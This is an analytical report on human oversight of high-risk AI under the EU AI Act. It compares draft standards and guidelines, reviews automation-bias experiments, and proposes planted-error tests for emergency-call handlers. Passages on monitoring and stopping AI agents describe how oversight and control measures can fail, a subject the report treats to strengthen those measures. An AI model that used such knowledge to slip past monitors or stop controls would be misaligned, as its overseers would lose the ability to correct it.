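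A person's ability to monitor, override or stop an AI system depends mostly on the instructions for use. VDE expected the European standard to cover the technical and organisational measures that the instructions must describe, and the competence that the deployer's designated people need. But according to CEN-CENELEC's scope statement, the draft is primarily for organisations that place systems on the market or put them into service, so an ambulance service that only uses a system is not its main audience.

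Gaps in responsibility can easily arise between the provider of an AI system and the organisation that uses it. Suppose a provider instructs an ambulance service to "ensure that sufficient trained staff respond promptly to alerts". The provider tested the alert with one manager and no queue, measured a response time of 44 seconds, and recorded a pass. The ambulance service bought the product with a CE marking, trained its managers, and kept the default setting, which routes alerts to them. On a busy Saturday, 39% of responses come too late. The provider can cite its instructions and the service can cite its training, but neither has tested the alerts with the service's own staff and workload.

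A better instruction would give the conditions under which the measure works. It would limit each person to seven alerts an hour and require the service to add staff or route alerts to handlers when that limit is exceeded. The service would then know what to do, and an authority could check the rota against the limit. The provider might resist because the figure would make its product look expensive to run.

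*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of penalties for ineffective oversight, argues that until late 2027 contracts will determine whether the human fallback is real, if anything does. It adds that a regulator is no better able than a client to verify that a person can override the system. That seems too pessimistic about the override button, which either could test in minutes, but more convincing about whether someone could use it during a busy night shift. In a comment on *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium discussion site, Priem Royce observes that whether intervention was possible at a given moment must be recorded then, or the information is lost. A contract could therefore require the software to record how many alerts were waiting each time someone responded to one.

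*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* raises the question of who is responsible for oversight, and suggests the developer or the recruiter. Under AESIA's approach, the deployer chooses how much autonomy the system gets and the provider builds the mechanisms for it. This does not fit easily with Article 14, which requires the provider to identify the oversight measures before sale. A provider that has tested its product only with a handler on every call should say so, and should not support a mode in which the software acts alone.

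ISO/IEC's *Requirements and guidance for the organizational implementation of human-machine teaming* may eventually help. It is meant to set requirements for organisations that use AI as well as those that make it, but it is still an early working draft.

### Independent reviewers for biometric identification

For remote biometric identification, the Act gives the standard a more definite requirement, that two people must separately confirm a match. CEN-CENELEC's draft has five clauses on this requirement, which cover technical prevention of unreviewed identifications, the review process and interface, reviewers' independence, documentation, and reviewers' competence.

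"Technical prevention" suggests that the product itself would withhold an identification until both reviews are complete, which is stronger than a written rule telling staff to wait. An assessor could test this by trying to release a match with only one confirmation, or with two from the same account.

Independence matters because a second reviewer adds little if they follow the first. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, wrongly confirms 10% of false matches:

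| How the second reviewer works | False matches that both confirm |
|---|---|
| Judges every match independently | 1% |
| Copies the first reviewer half the time | 5.5% |
| Always copies the first reviewer | 10% |

The interface can help by hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has decided. Even then, both reviewers will probably confirm more than 1% of false matches, because a blurred photograph that misleads one person is likely to mislead another. An assessor could test this with 200 known false matches. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 20 and their errors were independent, they would have about two errors in common. Eleven in common would be strong evidence that their errors were not independent.

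AESIA's guideline asks for a procedure that ensures separate verification but does not say how to keep the reviewers independent.

### How the other oversight documents compare

TS 8200 is the most technical of the alternatives. It treats controllability as a prerequisite of human oversight, and ISO/IEC gives two conditions for achieving it:

- The system can show its state to a controller well enough for the controller to control it.
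- The system can accept and carry out the controller's instructions, and they change its state.

Emergency-call software would fail the first condition if it froze while still displaying its last proposal. It would fail the second if it showed an accurate fault message but did not respond to the stop button.

The specification also separates safety from correct operation. In its example, a credit system wrongly predicts that an applicant will not repay and blocks the loan. It has failed to work as specified, but has not necessarily entered an unsafe state. A provider could misuse the term "safe state" by considering only the condition of the machine. A rejected applicant may lose a home, which the Act would treat as a matter of fundamental rights, so the definition of "unwanted consequences" needs to include effects on people.

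ISO/IEC's draft 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), applies to organisations of all types. The Spanish guideline is the most practical of the three, with worked examples of an insulin pump and a system for granting social aid, but it is not legally binding.

| Document | Requires | Recommends | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Has a clause of requirements on controllability, though its introduction calls the document primarily guidance | States that people can observe, test and reach through defined operations | Who the controller is; its introduction asks only for handover within "reasonable" time |
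| ISO/IEC 42105 (draft) | Nothing, because it is guidance | Ways for people to control and monitor AI systems | Any basis for failing a product |
| AESIA guideline | Nothing legally, though it says systems "must" allow immediate deactivation | Human validation of each action in most high-risk uses; records of the proposed and final actions; a test mode with deliberate errors | Time limits, workload limits and pass marks |

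TS 8200 is the best starting point for someone writing a test plan, because it has clauses on verification and validation, including functional and non-functional tests of control, and sample reports in its annexes. The provider would still have to add tests with human operators, because the specification covers any authorised external agent, human or machine. A test in which another program stops the system within 50 milliseconds does not show whether a tired shift manager could stop it in time.

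The Spanish guideline and the European draft may conflict on oversight after the fact. AESIA, the Spanish supervisor, describes "human-on-the-loop" oversight as intervention after a fully automated action, and does not particularly recommend it for high-risk systems because the effects on people's rights may be hard to undo. The European draft lists retrospective review as one of its three categories. A provider that relied on retrospective review alone might satisfy the European standard, depending on the conditions in that clause, but would not be following AESIA's advice.

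### Too many decisions to review one by one

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies the ways people can be involved in running AI systems, disagrees with the Spanish preference. It describes an overseer as someone who can intervene without taking part in every decision. It argues that a person who approves each output without scrutiny provides no meaningful oversight, and that a well-designed supervisory role can protect people better.

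The arithmetic supports this view for large volumes. Reading 10,000 job applications for 20 seconds each takes nearly 56 hours, so a recruiter given one day to approve them all would exercise very little judgement. For emergency calls, AESIA is probably right, since a handler is already on the line and can check the proposal with little extra effort. The choice should depend on whether the person has time to form their own view.

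AI agents make human oversight harder. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the abilities listed in Article 14 presuppose a kind of control that is difficult to establish over agents in practice. If an agent took 2,000 steps an hour, checking each step for 20 seconds would require about eleven people, and they would lack the context needed to understand the steps.

It is more workable to require human approval only for steps that are hard to undo. The emergency-call agent could look up earlier calls, request a translation and check ambulance positions without approval, since these steps change nothing outside the system. It would need a handler's approval to set a low priority or close a call. The handler should see the caller's original words alongside the agent's summary, because a handler who relied on a mistaken summary would repeat the mistake.

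Reviewers can check the remaining steps by sampling. If the agent gives five callers a day the wrong priority and staff review a random 2% of all calls, they have about a 10% chance of catching at least one error on a given day and a 95% chance within 30 days, assuming they recognise the errors. By then, about 150 callers will have been given the wrong priority. Sampling can find recurring faults, but it cannot be the only protection where a single fault can kill someone.

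Automated monitors can check every step and pause an agent faster than a person could, and TS 8200 allows for a controller that is not human. But Article 14 requires that natural persons can oversee the system, so someone still has to set the monitor's limits, receive its alerts and be able to stop the agent. The provider also has to test the monitor, because it will make errors too.

Stopping an agent safely takes more planning than stopping a single model. In TS 8200, a "control point" is a place where someone can apply control, and a "span of control" is the set of control points that serves a particular purpose. The span for stopping an agent should include any other agents it has given work to and any messages waiting to be sent. An assessor could start a task that uses a translation agent, press stop, and check that no component does anything further.

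A stop can also cause harm if it comes partway through an action. Suppose the agent reassigns an ambulance in two steps, first cancelling the old vehicle and then sending a new one. A stop between the two would leave the patient with no ambulance. The reassignment should therefore be an atomic operation, which ISO/IEC defines as one that is guaranteed to be "either performed or not performed". TS 8200 also warns that a deep learning system may always have states that nobody identified in advance, so the provider should test the stop button under unexpected conditions as well as from the states in its design documents.

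### What still lacks a number or a test

Several of the quantities in this analysis have no agreed value. The Spanish guideline gives none of them, and the headings of the European draft do not show any:

- the share of interventions that must happen in time;
- the number of alerts or systems that one person may handle;
- the longest acceptable time to reach a safe state;
- the size of a retrospective sample, and how soon someone must review it;
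- how closely two biometric reviewers' errors may coincide before they no longer count as independent.

Setting a single value for all sectors, such as a response time of sixty seconds, would make little sense, because that is too slow for some machines and much faster than necessary for a loan application. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* adds that the effectiveness of oversight depends on technology, individuals and context together, and that there is no ground truth for "safe enough". Assessors also face a choice between simple checklists that may not work and empirical tests that take a lot of resources, according to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025).

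For timing, a standard could get most of the benefit of a test with modest effort. It could require the provider to declare the time limit, the workload and the share of responses that will meet the limit, and specify how to check them. For the shift manager, the provider might declare that 95% of alerts will get a response within 60 seconds, at up to seven alerts an hour. If the assessor ran 59 simulated alerts at that workload and every response was in time, the result would support the claim with 95% confidence, provided the simulated alerts were representative of real ones.

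## Testing whether human overseers catch errors

The handler who accepted the wrong priority for the man with the stroke had a working override button, so an assessor who checked only the button would have passed the system. Whether people notice wrong outputs is a separate question, which psychologists studied first in aviation and later in medicine.

Ben Green drew on this evidence in his 2021 paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which reviewed 41 policies. He argued that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, and that the policies therefore make faulty algorithms look legitimate. He wanted public bodies to produce evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. The AI Act requires oversight but does not explicitly require that evidence.

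*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which Green and Chen had participants make predictions from pretrial case files, with or without an algorithm's risk score. Participants who saw the score were still less accurate than the algorithm alone. More recent studies have tested professionals, often by planting errors.

### Doctors who accepted wrong advice

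*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found one of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
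|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misrated more than half of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The help that right suggestions give may explain part of the accuracy gap, but not all of it. In a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice lowered accuracy below the level people reached with no advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

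Training does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. About 70% of participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician.

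The average understates the effect because half of the treatment group's cases came with correct advice. If those cases were unaffected, the drop on the other three was about 28 points. An assessor using a checklist would have marked all of these doctors as aware of automation bias.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports on a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients did even worse, catching between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

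It is unclear whether people defer to machines more than to other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment in which humans wrote all the advice but researchers labelled some of it as AI-generated. Inaccurate advice reduced accuracy under either label. For an assessor, this question matters less than whether overseers accept errors, because a wrong priority delays the ambulance whatever the reason for accepting it.

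### Overseers who rejected good advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a JRC experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, found the opposite tendency. The team recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done an arithmetic task or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

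The researchers divided the professionals into three groups: 460 decided alone, 474 received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 received them from a "generic" AI that considered both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told participants who had an AI which kind it was, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

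The warning made no visible difference, since participants followed both systems equally, though not very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI.

The AI still influenced the outcomes. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic AI, participants discriminated against women and Italians. People overrode the fair AI partly to suit their own preferences, which Gaudeul and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion.

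A provider that only counted overrides would have correctly concluded that these professionals were exercising plenty of independent judgement, but would have missed that the discriminatory recommendations still had an effect. In follow-up interviews, participants said they needed better guidance on when to override, and that nobody told them whether their decisions had been right.

A trial in Copenhagen is closer to the emergency-call example. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2021), Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested software that analysed live emergency calls and generated a warning when it detected a possible cardiac arrest. A random draw determined whether the dispatcher saw each warning. Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%) with the warning and 304 of 336 (90.5%) without it, a difference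 that could easily be due to chance.

Dispatchers therefore missed 22 arrests despite a correct warning on the screen. But about 82% of the warnings were false, so they had good reason to be sceptical. The software dates from 2018 or earlier, and a current model might give fewer false warnings. Still, the trial shows that accurate software does not automatically improve its users' decisions.

### Where review worked

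Human review has worked well in some settings. *For the record* reports that review reduced clinically significant errors in doctors' notes produced by speech-recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review probably worked well here because the reviewer can compare the note with what the doctor said. *For the record* warns that omissions may be harder to spot, because the reviewer has to notice that something is missing. However, the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as other errors.

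A warning about the particular case can also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial with 72 physicians trained in AI, where ChatGPT's recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases. One group saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. It scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the group without these aids (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the aids together, so it doesn't show which one worked. The ratings also came from three other AI models, so they would be little help with an error that all of them made.

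In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), participants made their own identification before seeing an AI's advice and could then change it. Cadets at the US Military Academy switched to wrong advice in 3.9% of cases, and members of the public in 9.0%. These rates are far lower than in the mammogram experiment, although the two studies count errors differently. Answering first may have made participants less likely to follow wrong advice.

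Motivation probably matters too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Low motivation can't explain every case of automation bias, because the radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan were also experts on familiar tasks.

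*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports that, among other remedies, training and confidence scores have helped inconsistently. For certain tasks, people and systems together made more accurate decisions when the system proposed a set of answers and the person had to choose from it. Restricting choices this way would be risky in a control room, because a set containing only priorities 3 and 4 would prevent the handler from choosing priority 1.

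Call handlers' one big advantage is that they can hear the caller. The software could preserve this advantage by having handlers enter their own priority for the call before it shows a proposal. This would take a few seconds per call, and a test could show whether it is worth the time.

### Hit rates, false alarms and sensitivity

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, describe effective oversight as oversight that reliably reduces the risks of using a system. They analyse it with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people distinguish a signal from background noise. For a call handler, the signal is a wrong proposal, and each call has one of four results:

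| | The proposal is wrong | The proposal is right |
|---|---|---|
| The handler corrects or changes it | Hit | False alarm |
| The handler accepts it | Miss | Correct rejection (no error, and the handler reports none) |

The hit rate *H* is the share of wrong proposals that the handler corrects. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of right proposals that the handler changes. Sensitivity combines the two:

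d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0. Suppose a handler catches 80% of wrong proposals and changes 10% of right ones. Then z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d′, the difference between them, is about 2.1. A handler who changed proposals at random would have equal hit and false-alarm rates, and therefore a d′ of 0, however many changes they made.

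Two handlers with the same d′ can behave very differently because one needs more evidence before intervening. The table shows three handlers with a d′ of 2.1, each dealing with 10,000 calls, of which the software gets 200 wrong.

| Handler | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong proposals left | Right proposals changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant to intervene | 50% | 1.7% | 100 | about 165 |
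| In between | 80% | 10% | 40 | 980 |
| Quick to intervene | 95% | 32% | 10 | about 3,100 |

The share of the software's errors left after review is 1 − *H*. At the hit rates in Biro's study, between 134 and 150 of the 200 errors would remain.

Review can also add errors. The handler with an 80% hit rate removes 160 errors but also changes 980 correct proposals. If each of those 980 changes produced a wrong priority, the total number of wrong priorities would rise from 200 to 1,020. Review by this handler would reduce the total only if the false-alarm rate were below about 1.6%. A test should count the two kinds of error separately, because raising a minor call's priority ties up an ambulance, while lowering an urgent call's priority can kill someone.

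The Copenhagen trial, in which the signal is the cardiac arrest itself, shows why a hit rate alone can mislead. The software recognised 85.0% of arrests and the dispatchers 77.5%, but the software also raised false alarms on 2.6% of other calls, compared with 0.4% for the dispatchers. These figures give a d′ of about 3.0 for the software and 3.4 for the dispatchers, so the dispatchers were better at telling arrests from other calls. They missed more arrests because they needed stronger evidence before identifying one.

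### A planted-error test for emergency calls

An assessor can't use ordinary logs to measure the share of errors that overseers catch, because nobody knows which accepted proposals were wrong. Planting known errors makes it possible to measure this. AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, recommends a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs and records how people respond. In its insulin pump example, the doctor has to notice an inappropriate dose, mark it as wrong and enter the right one.

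AESIA gives no numbers or pass mark. For the emergency-call system, a standard could require something like this:

1. A panel of clinicians agrees on the correct priority for a set of recorded or re-enacted calls.
2. The tester gives some of these calls a wrong proposal, based on failures that have really happened. The set includes failures that are missing from the provider's risk file, such as the slurred speech of the man with the stroke.
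3. Randomly chosen handlers work through the calls on the normal software, at normal workload, without knowing which proposals are wrong.
4. The log records each proposal, the handler's final priority and the time.
5. The tester counts a hit only if the handler sets the correct priority within the reaction time that the provider has declared, and reports the false-alarm rate alongside the hit rate.
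6. Other handlers take the same calls with no proposals on the screen.

The last step shows whether the software makes people better or worse at the task. If handlers recognise 95% of urgent calls without the software but 85% with it, the software has introduced errors that they don't catch.

#### How many errors to plant

Suppose the standard requires a miss rate below 5%. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, handlers would catch each planted error with probability 0.95, and would catch all *n* of them with probability 0.95ⁿ. To conclude at 95% confidence that the miss rate is lower, the tester needs a number of errors that makes this probability 5% or less:

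0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

A test needs at least 59 errors for handlers with a 5% miss rate to have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. That chance is 5.1% with 58 errors and 4.8% with 59.

A test that allows no misses is harsh on good teams. If a team really misses only 2% of errors, it has a 30% chance of catching all 59. Larger tests can allow a few misses and give the same assurance:

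| Misses allowed | Planted errors needed | Chance that a team with a 2% miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 63% |

The tester has to choose the number of errors before starting. Otherwise a provider could fail a test that uses 59 errors, add another 34 and claim a pass.

The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent and typical of those in real use. Fifty-nine versions of one mistake would show only that handlers can spot that mistake, and 59 errors given to the best handler would show little about anyone else. Even a well-chosen sample measures only the team's average, which can hide one person who accepts everything.

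#### Realistic errors

For years, airports have used a similar test called threat image projection, which inserts pictures of bombs, guns and knives into X-ray images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices them. Under EU regulation, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they return to work (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

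Their study also shows how such a test can give misleading results. They asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images from one European airport. About 34% had a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of the images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag. Screeners who learn to spot the flaws may score well without getting better at finding weapons.

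In an emergency-call test, a call might seem artificial because an actor exaggerates slurred speech or the planted transcript is absurd. Recordings of real failures would help, if the service can lawfully use them. The tester could also ask handlers afterwards which calls seemed artificial.

A provider has an incentive to plant easy errors. Riz à Porta and colleagues measured the difficulty of each threat image as the share of its appearances that screeners missed. A standard could use the same measure to set the mix of easy and hard errors, once several control rooms had shared their results.

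#### Rare errors

People are worse at finding things that seldom occur. Airport screeners see few real weapons, so they become less inclined to report one, and airports plant images of weapons partly to counteract this. Similarly, as the software makes fewer errors, call handlers may catch a smaller share of those that remain.

The published experiments probably overstate how well overseers catch errors, since the advice was wrong in 30% of the later mammogram cases and in half of the Pakistani trial's cases. A test with a lower, more realistic error rate takes much longer. At three minutes per call, a test with 59 planted errors takes about 30 hours (590 calls) if 10% of the calls contain one, and nearly 150 hours (2,950 calls) if only 2% do.

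Airports address this problem by planting errors in live work. AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, since in live use they could cause a real mistake. That seems right for emergency calls, because deliberately assigning priority 3 to a real cardiac arrest could be fatal. Handlers could instead take a few test calls every week, which would let them see errors more often and give them the feedback that the JRC's participants lacked.

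#### Fatigue

*Keeping an Eye on AI* lists deficits in attention, motivation and training among the reasons overseers can miss a warning sign. Some of the planted errors should therefore appear at the end of a night shift, because a test of a fresh team at ten in the morning would reveal little about how overseers perform then.

But splitting the sample weakens the conclusion. If the last two hours of a shift contain 30 of the 59 errors and handlers catch them all, the tester can conclude only that the miss rate in those hours is below about 10%. To show that it is below 5%, the tester would need 59 errors in those two hours alone.

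#### The pass mark

A miss rate of 5% is a demanding target. Trained screeners at the airport in the X-ray study caught an average of 88% of planted threats. A team with that hit rate would have about a 1 in 1,900 chance of catching 59 in a row. If a standard set this target for every system, many providers would probably fail or plant easier errors.

The right figure depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In Copenhagen, if dispatchers had followed every warning, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, or about 28 for each extra arrest. That might be acceptable in a city with spare ambulances but not in one with long queues. The provider has no special authority to decide this, and could choose a figure it already knows its product meets.

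Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if companies justify it in hindsight. A standard for all sectors could at least require the provider to declare the pass mark and the reasons for it before testing. It could also require that people using the system make serious errors no more often than people working without it. This comparison suits both exam marking and ambulance services, though it too needs a sample large enough to reveal a real difference.

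### How much the European draft can specify

Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that overseers can remain aware of automation bias. The European draft standard on human oversight seems to go further, because its contents page, from CEN-CENELEC, lists a clause on testing for automation bias as well as one on awareness of it. The testing clause is less than a page long, since it and the next clause both start on page 21. The draft's only annex maps it to the AI Act, so there is no annex with a test procedure.

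The clause is so short that it probably doesn't cover sample size, the choice of errors, fatigue or the pass mark in detail, although it could refer to another document. A provider might then be able to satisfy it with a questionnaire that asks staff how far they trust the system. The doctors in Pakistan could well have given excellent answers to such a questionnaire, but their answers wouldn't have shown whether they could catch errors.

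A one-paragraph clause could still be demanding. It could require the provider to plant at least 59 errors drawn from real failures, report how many the overseers catch and how many false alarms they raise, and repeat the test without the system's proposals. The examples and statistics could go in guidance. JTC 21 could still add the clause when it deals with comments from the public enquiry.

### Testing staff whom the provider has never met

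The main objection to a planted-error test is that a provider cannot test every deployer's staff. A company might sell call-priority software to 200 control rooms, each with its own rota, training and staff turnover. The company has no authority over those employees, and good results in one control room may not carry over to another. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat the test after a software update or staff changes.

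The objection is partly valid, but it mainly supports dividing the work between provider and deployer. The provider can test the design with a varied sample of handlers before sale. This would reveal, for example, that a green tick beside each proposal makes people accept more of the wrong ones. Under AESIA's guideline, the provider then supplies the forced-error mode, and the deployer uses it before launch and in training. Thirty handlers could complete the 590-call test in an hour each.

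The law supports this division only in part. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes an asymmetric division of responsibility, in which providers must enable awareness of automation bias, but much of the bias arises where deployers use the system. The European draft is also mainly for providers, so it can't directly oblige an ambulance service to run a test. But Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use. If the standard required providers to include the test in those instructions, with a pass mark and a date for repeating it, the deployer couldn't ignore it.

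Small deployers would find this test harder to run. A company with two recruiters can't spare 30 hours for it, and 59 errors split between two people would show little about how well either catches errors at the end of a long day. Several small companies could pool their results through the provider, which would show whether the product works for firms like theirs, but not how well each recruiter performs.

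Pooling the results might also make staff more willing to take part. A handler who expects a manager to use the score in a pay review has good reason to look for the planted calls, or to raise every doubtful call to priority 1. The provider needs the miss rate for each type of error, but rarely needs to know which handlers missed the errors. The ambulance service does need to identify a handler who accepts everything, but, like the airports, it can then give that handler more training and another test.

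## What certification suites add

The planted-error test would give an assessor real evidence about call handlers, but someone has to be required to run it. A certification suite could impose that requirement, because it pairs each criterion with the evidence needed to satisfy it. Existing suites specify this evidence more thoroughly for logs than for the people who oversee a system.

### From a criterion to a verdict

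IEEE (2022) published the top level of its accountability criteria in a specification that it labels, in capitals, as not an IEEE standard. Each criterion is a row in a table. For the emergency-call system, the row on human oversight would work like this:

1. **Requirement.** People must be able to understand the system and intervene in it throughout its life cycle. The organisation must also limit the harm that a mistaken intervention could do.
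2. **Impact level.** The assessor first rates the product's risks. A product that is likely to injure people must meet every criterion in the suite, so this one applies.
3. **Duty holder.** The row lists developers, integrators, operators, maintainers and regulators.
4. **Evidence.** There are six items: tools that explain the system's behaviour, "reasonable and proportionate" human review, a protocol for intervening, a protocol for "black box" scenarios, management's sign-off of the intended use and its risks, and a chart of who is responsible for what.
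5. **Score.** The assessor gives a score from 1 to 5. The usual pass mark is 3, though a particularly risky element may need more.
6. **Verdict.** The product passes if it reaches the pass mark and the assessor has no critical findings.

This is more useful to an assessor than Article 14 alone. The assessor can easily see if the company has no protocol for intervening, and the company knows in advance what to bring.

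The duty-holder column is less helpful. It lists both the software company and the ambulance service, but nothing shows which of them supplies which item. Seven of the suite's eight top-level criteria list all five groups, and the eighth omits only the regulator.

A bigger weakness is that the company could supply all six items for the system that failed the man with the stroke. An assessor could see the explanation screen, the protocols, the signature and the chart and still not know how many wrong proposals the handlers accept.

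### What the IEEE suites contain

In their 2023 review for the JRC, Soler Garrido and colleagues examined three IEEE certification suites from December 2019. Each suite divides its criteria into "drivers", which support a quality such as accountability, and "inhibitors", which undermine it. The reviewers scored the suites on the same scale as the standards, with a maximum of 1.

| Suite | Human oversight | Record keeping | Most relevant contents |
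|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 0.56 | 0.25 | Thresholds that trigger human intervention; early warnings; records of inputs, outputs, errors and modifications |
| Transparency | 0.38 | 0.38 | Dashboards; allowance for false alarms; sampled inputs and outputs; immutable records |
| Bias | 0.25 | 0.25 | Monitoring and correction of biased behaviour; checks on logging and traceability |

The accountability suite scored 0.56 for oversight, the highest in the review. It covered who intervenes and when, which the IEEE transparency standard mostly left out. It called for thresholds and for evidence that people understood which decisions the system automated, used their own judgement and had an active role. In the control room, one threshold might be the confidence of 0.6 below which the software warns the handler. An assessor using the suite would look for such a threshold, but finding it would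 prove little, because the man with the stroke got the wrong priority at a confidence of 0.91, above the threshold.

#### Rubber-stamping

The accountability suite also has a criterion against "rubber stamping". IEEE uses the term for companies that treat ethics as a formality to get a certificate, also known as ethics washing, rather than for handlers who accept every proposal. The evidence includes annual reports, minutes of board meetings on ethics, and questionnaires from business partners. A company with good records could therefore pass even if its customers' staff approved every proposal within four seconds.

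#### Logs of every input

The suites became stricter about record keeping after the JRC's review. The 2019 transparency suite covered sampling, and a sample could easily have missed the stroke call. The published version (IEEE, 2022) requires logging the system's behaviour or outcome "for every input" and sending the logs periodically to a central server for audit, even for low-impact products.

This requirement doesn't depend on the provider's risk analysis, so the log would include the stroke call even though nobody had thought of slurred speech. It is more definite in this respect than anything visible in the European logging draft.

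The accountability suite adds logs of what was done with the system "by whom, how, and when". Together, the two criteria cover the input, the output, the handler's action and the time, which is most of the seven-field record an investigator would need. Neither includes the model version or the system's confidence.

Moving logs to another server also makes them harder to alter, but IEEE doesn't specify who should control the server or how often "periodically" is. If the server belongs to the provider and receives logs once a month, the provider has plenty of time to change them. Logging only a reference to each emergency call recording would protect callers' privacy better, but an assessor who read "every input" literally might reject the log.

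The suite lists records in "immutable/indelible forms" as evidence but doesn't say how to test whether they are immutable. One company might submit a hash chain and deposit its latest value with a third party. Another might submit a database that ordinary users can't edit but an administrator can. An assessor who tried to change a record from an administrator's account would soon see the difference, but one who only read descriptions of the two systems might accept both.

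### The JRC's mixed verdict

Soler Garrido and colleagues thought a carefully chosen subset of the criteria could become a basis for assessing high-risk systems. The evidence in the suites fits the technical documentation and quality management records that the Act requires anyway. The suites also covered human oversight and record keeping, on which there were few international standards.

Their main reservation was that the suites covered many subjects thinly. The accountability suite received a score for all seven legal requirements in the comparison, but only its oversight score was above 0.38. About half of its criteria did not apply directly to the Act's requirements, or were repetitive, abstract or unspecific. The transparency standard P7001 received only three scores, but one was 0.75.

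The suites' wording was often vague. In the transparency suite, the reviewers picked out phrases such as "appropriate", "adequate", "right mechanism", "be mindful of" and "well communicated". They also found little guidance on how to assign scores, so the result could depend largely on the assessor. They called the scale for accountability subjective.

In their comments on the bias suite, the reviewers suggested guidance on choosing metrics, thresholds and triggers for intervention, and evidence such as confusion matrices, tables that count each kind of right and wrong output. The equivalent for human oversight would be a table of the handlers' hits, misses and false alarms.

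Some of these faults were understandable in a document from 2019. The reviewers expected IEEE to refine the scoring with experience and noted that it had since developed a full certification process that might address several of their criticisms.

### What became of the suites

That process is IEEE CertifAIEd, which has a fourth suite, on privacy. IEEE's guide for developers describes four phases:

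1. The company and an authorised assessor agree on the scope of the assessment.
2. They draw up a profile of the product's ethical risks and benefits, using 26 values such as dignity, trust and fairness. The assessor uses the profile to decide which suites apply.
3. The company collects evidence for each criterion, and the assessor comments on it. The company then compiles a document called the Case for Ethics, which argues that the system and its use are ethically sound.
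4. A separate certifier reviews the Case for Ethics, reports on each criterion, and issues a certificate if the product meets them.

#### Whether CertifAIEd answers the criticisms

The profile partly addresses the complaint about breadth, since a company no longer has to work through criteria that have little to do with its product. But an assessment may use any subset of the four suites, as Schabus explains in *The IEEE CertifAIEd Framework for AI Ethics*, so it can omit important requirements. If the assessor of the emergency-call software left out the transparency suite, the assessment would no longer require the software to log every input.

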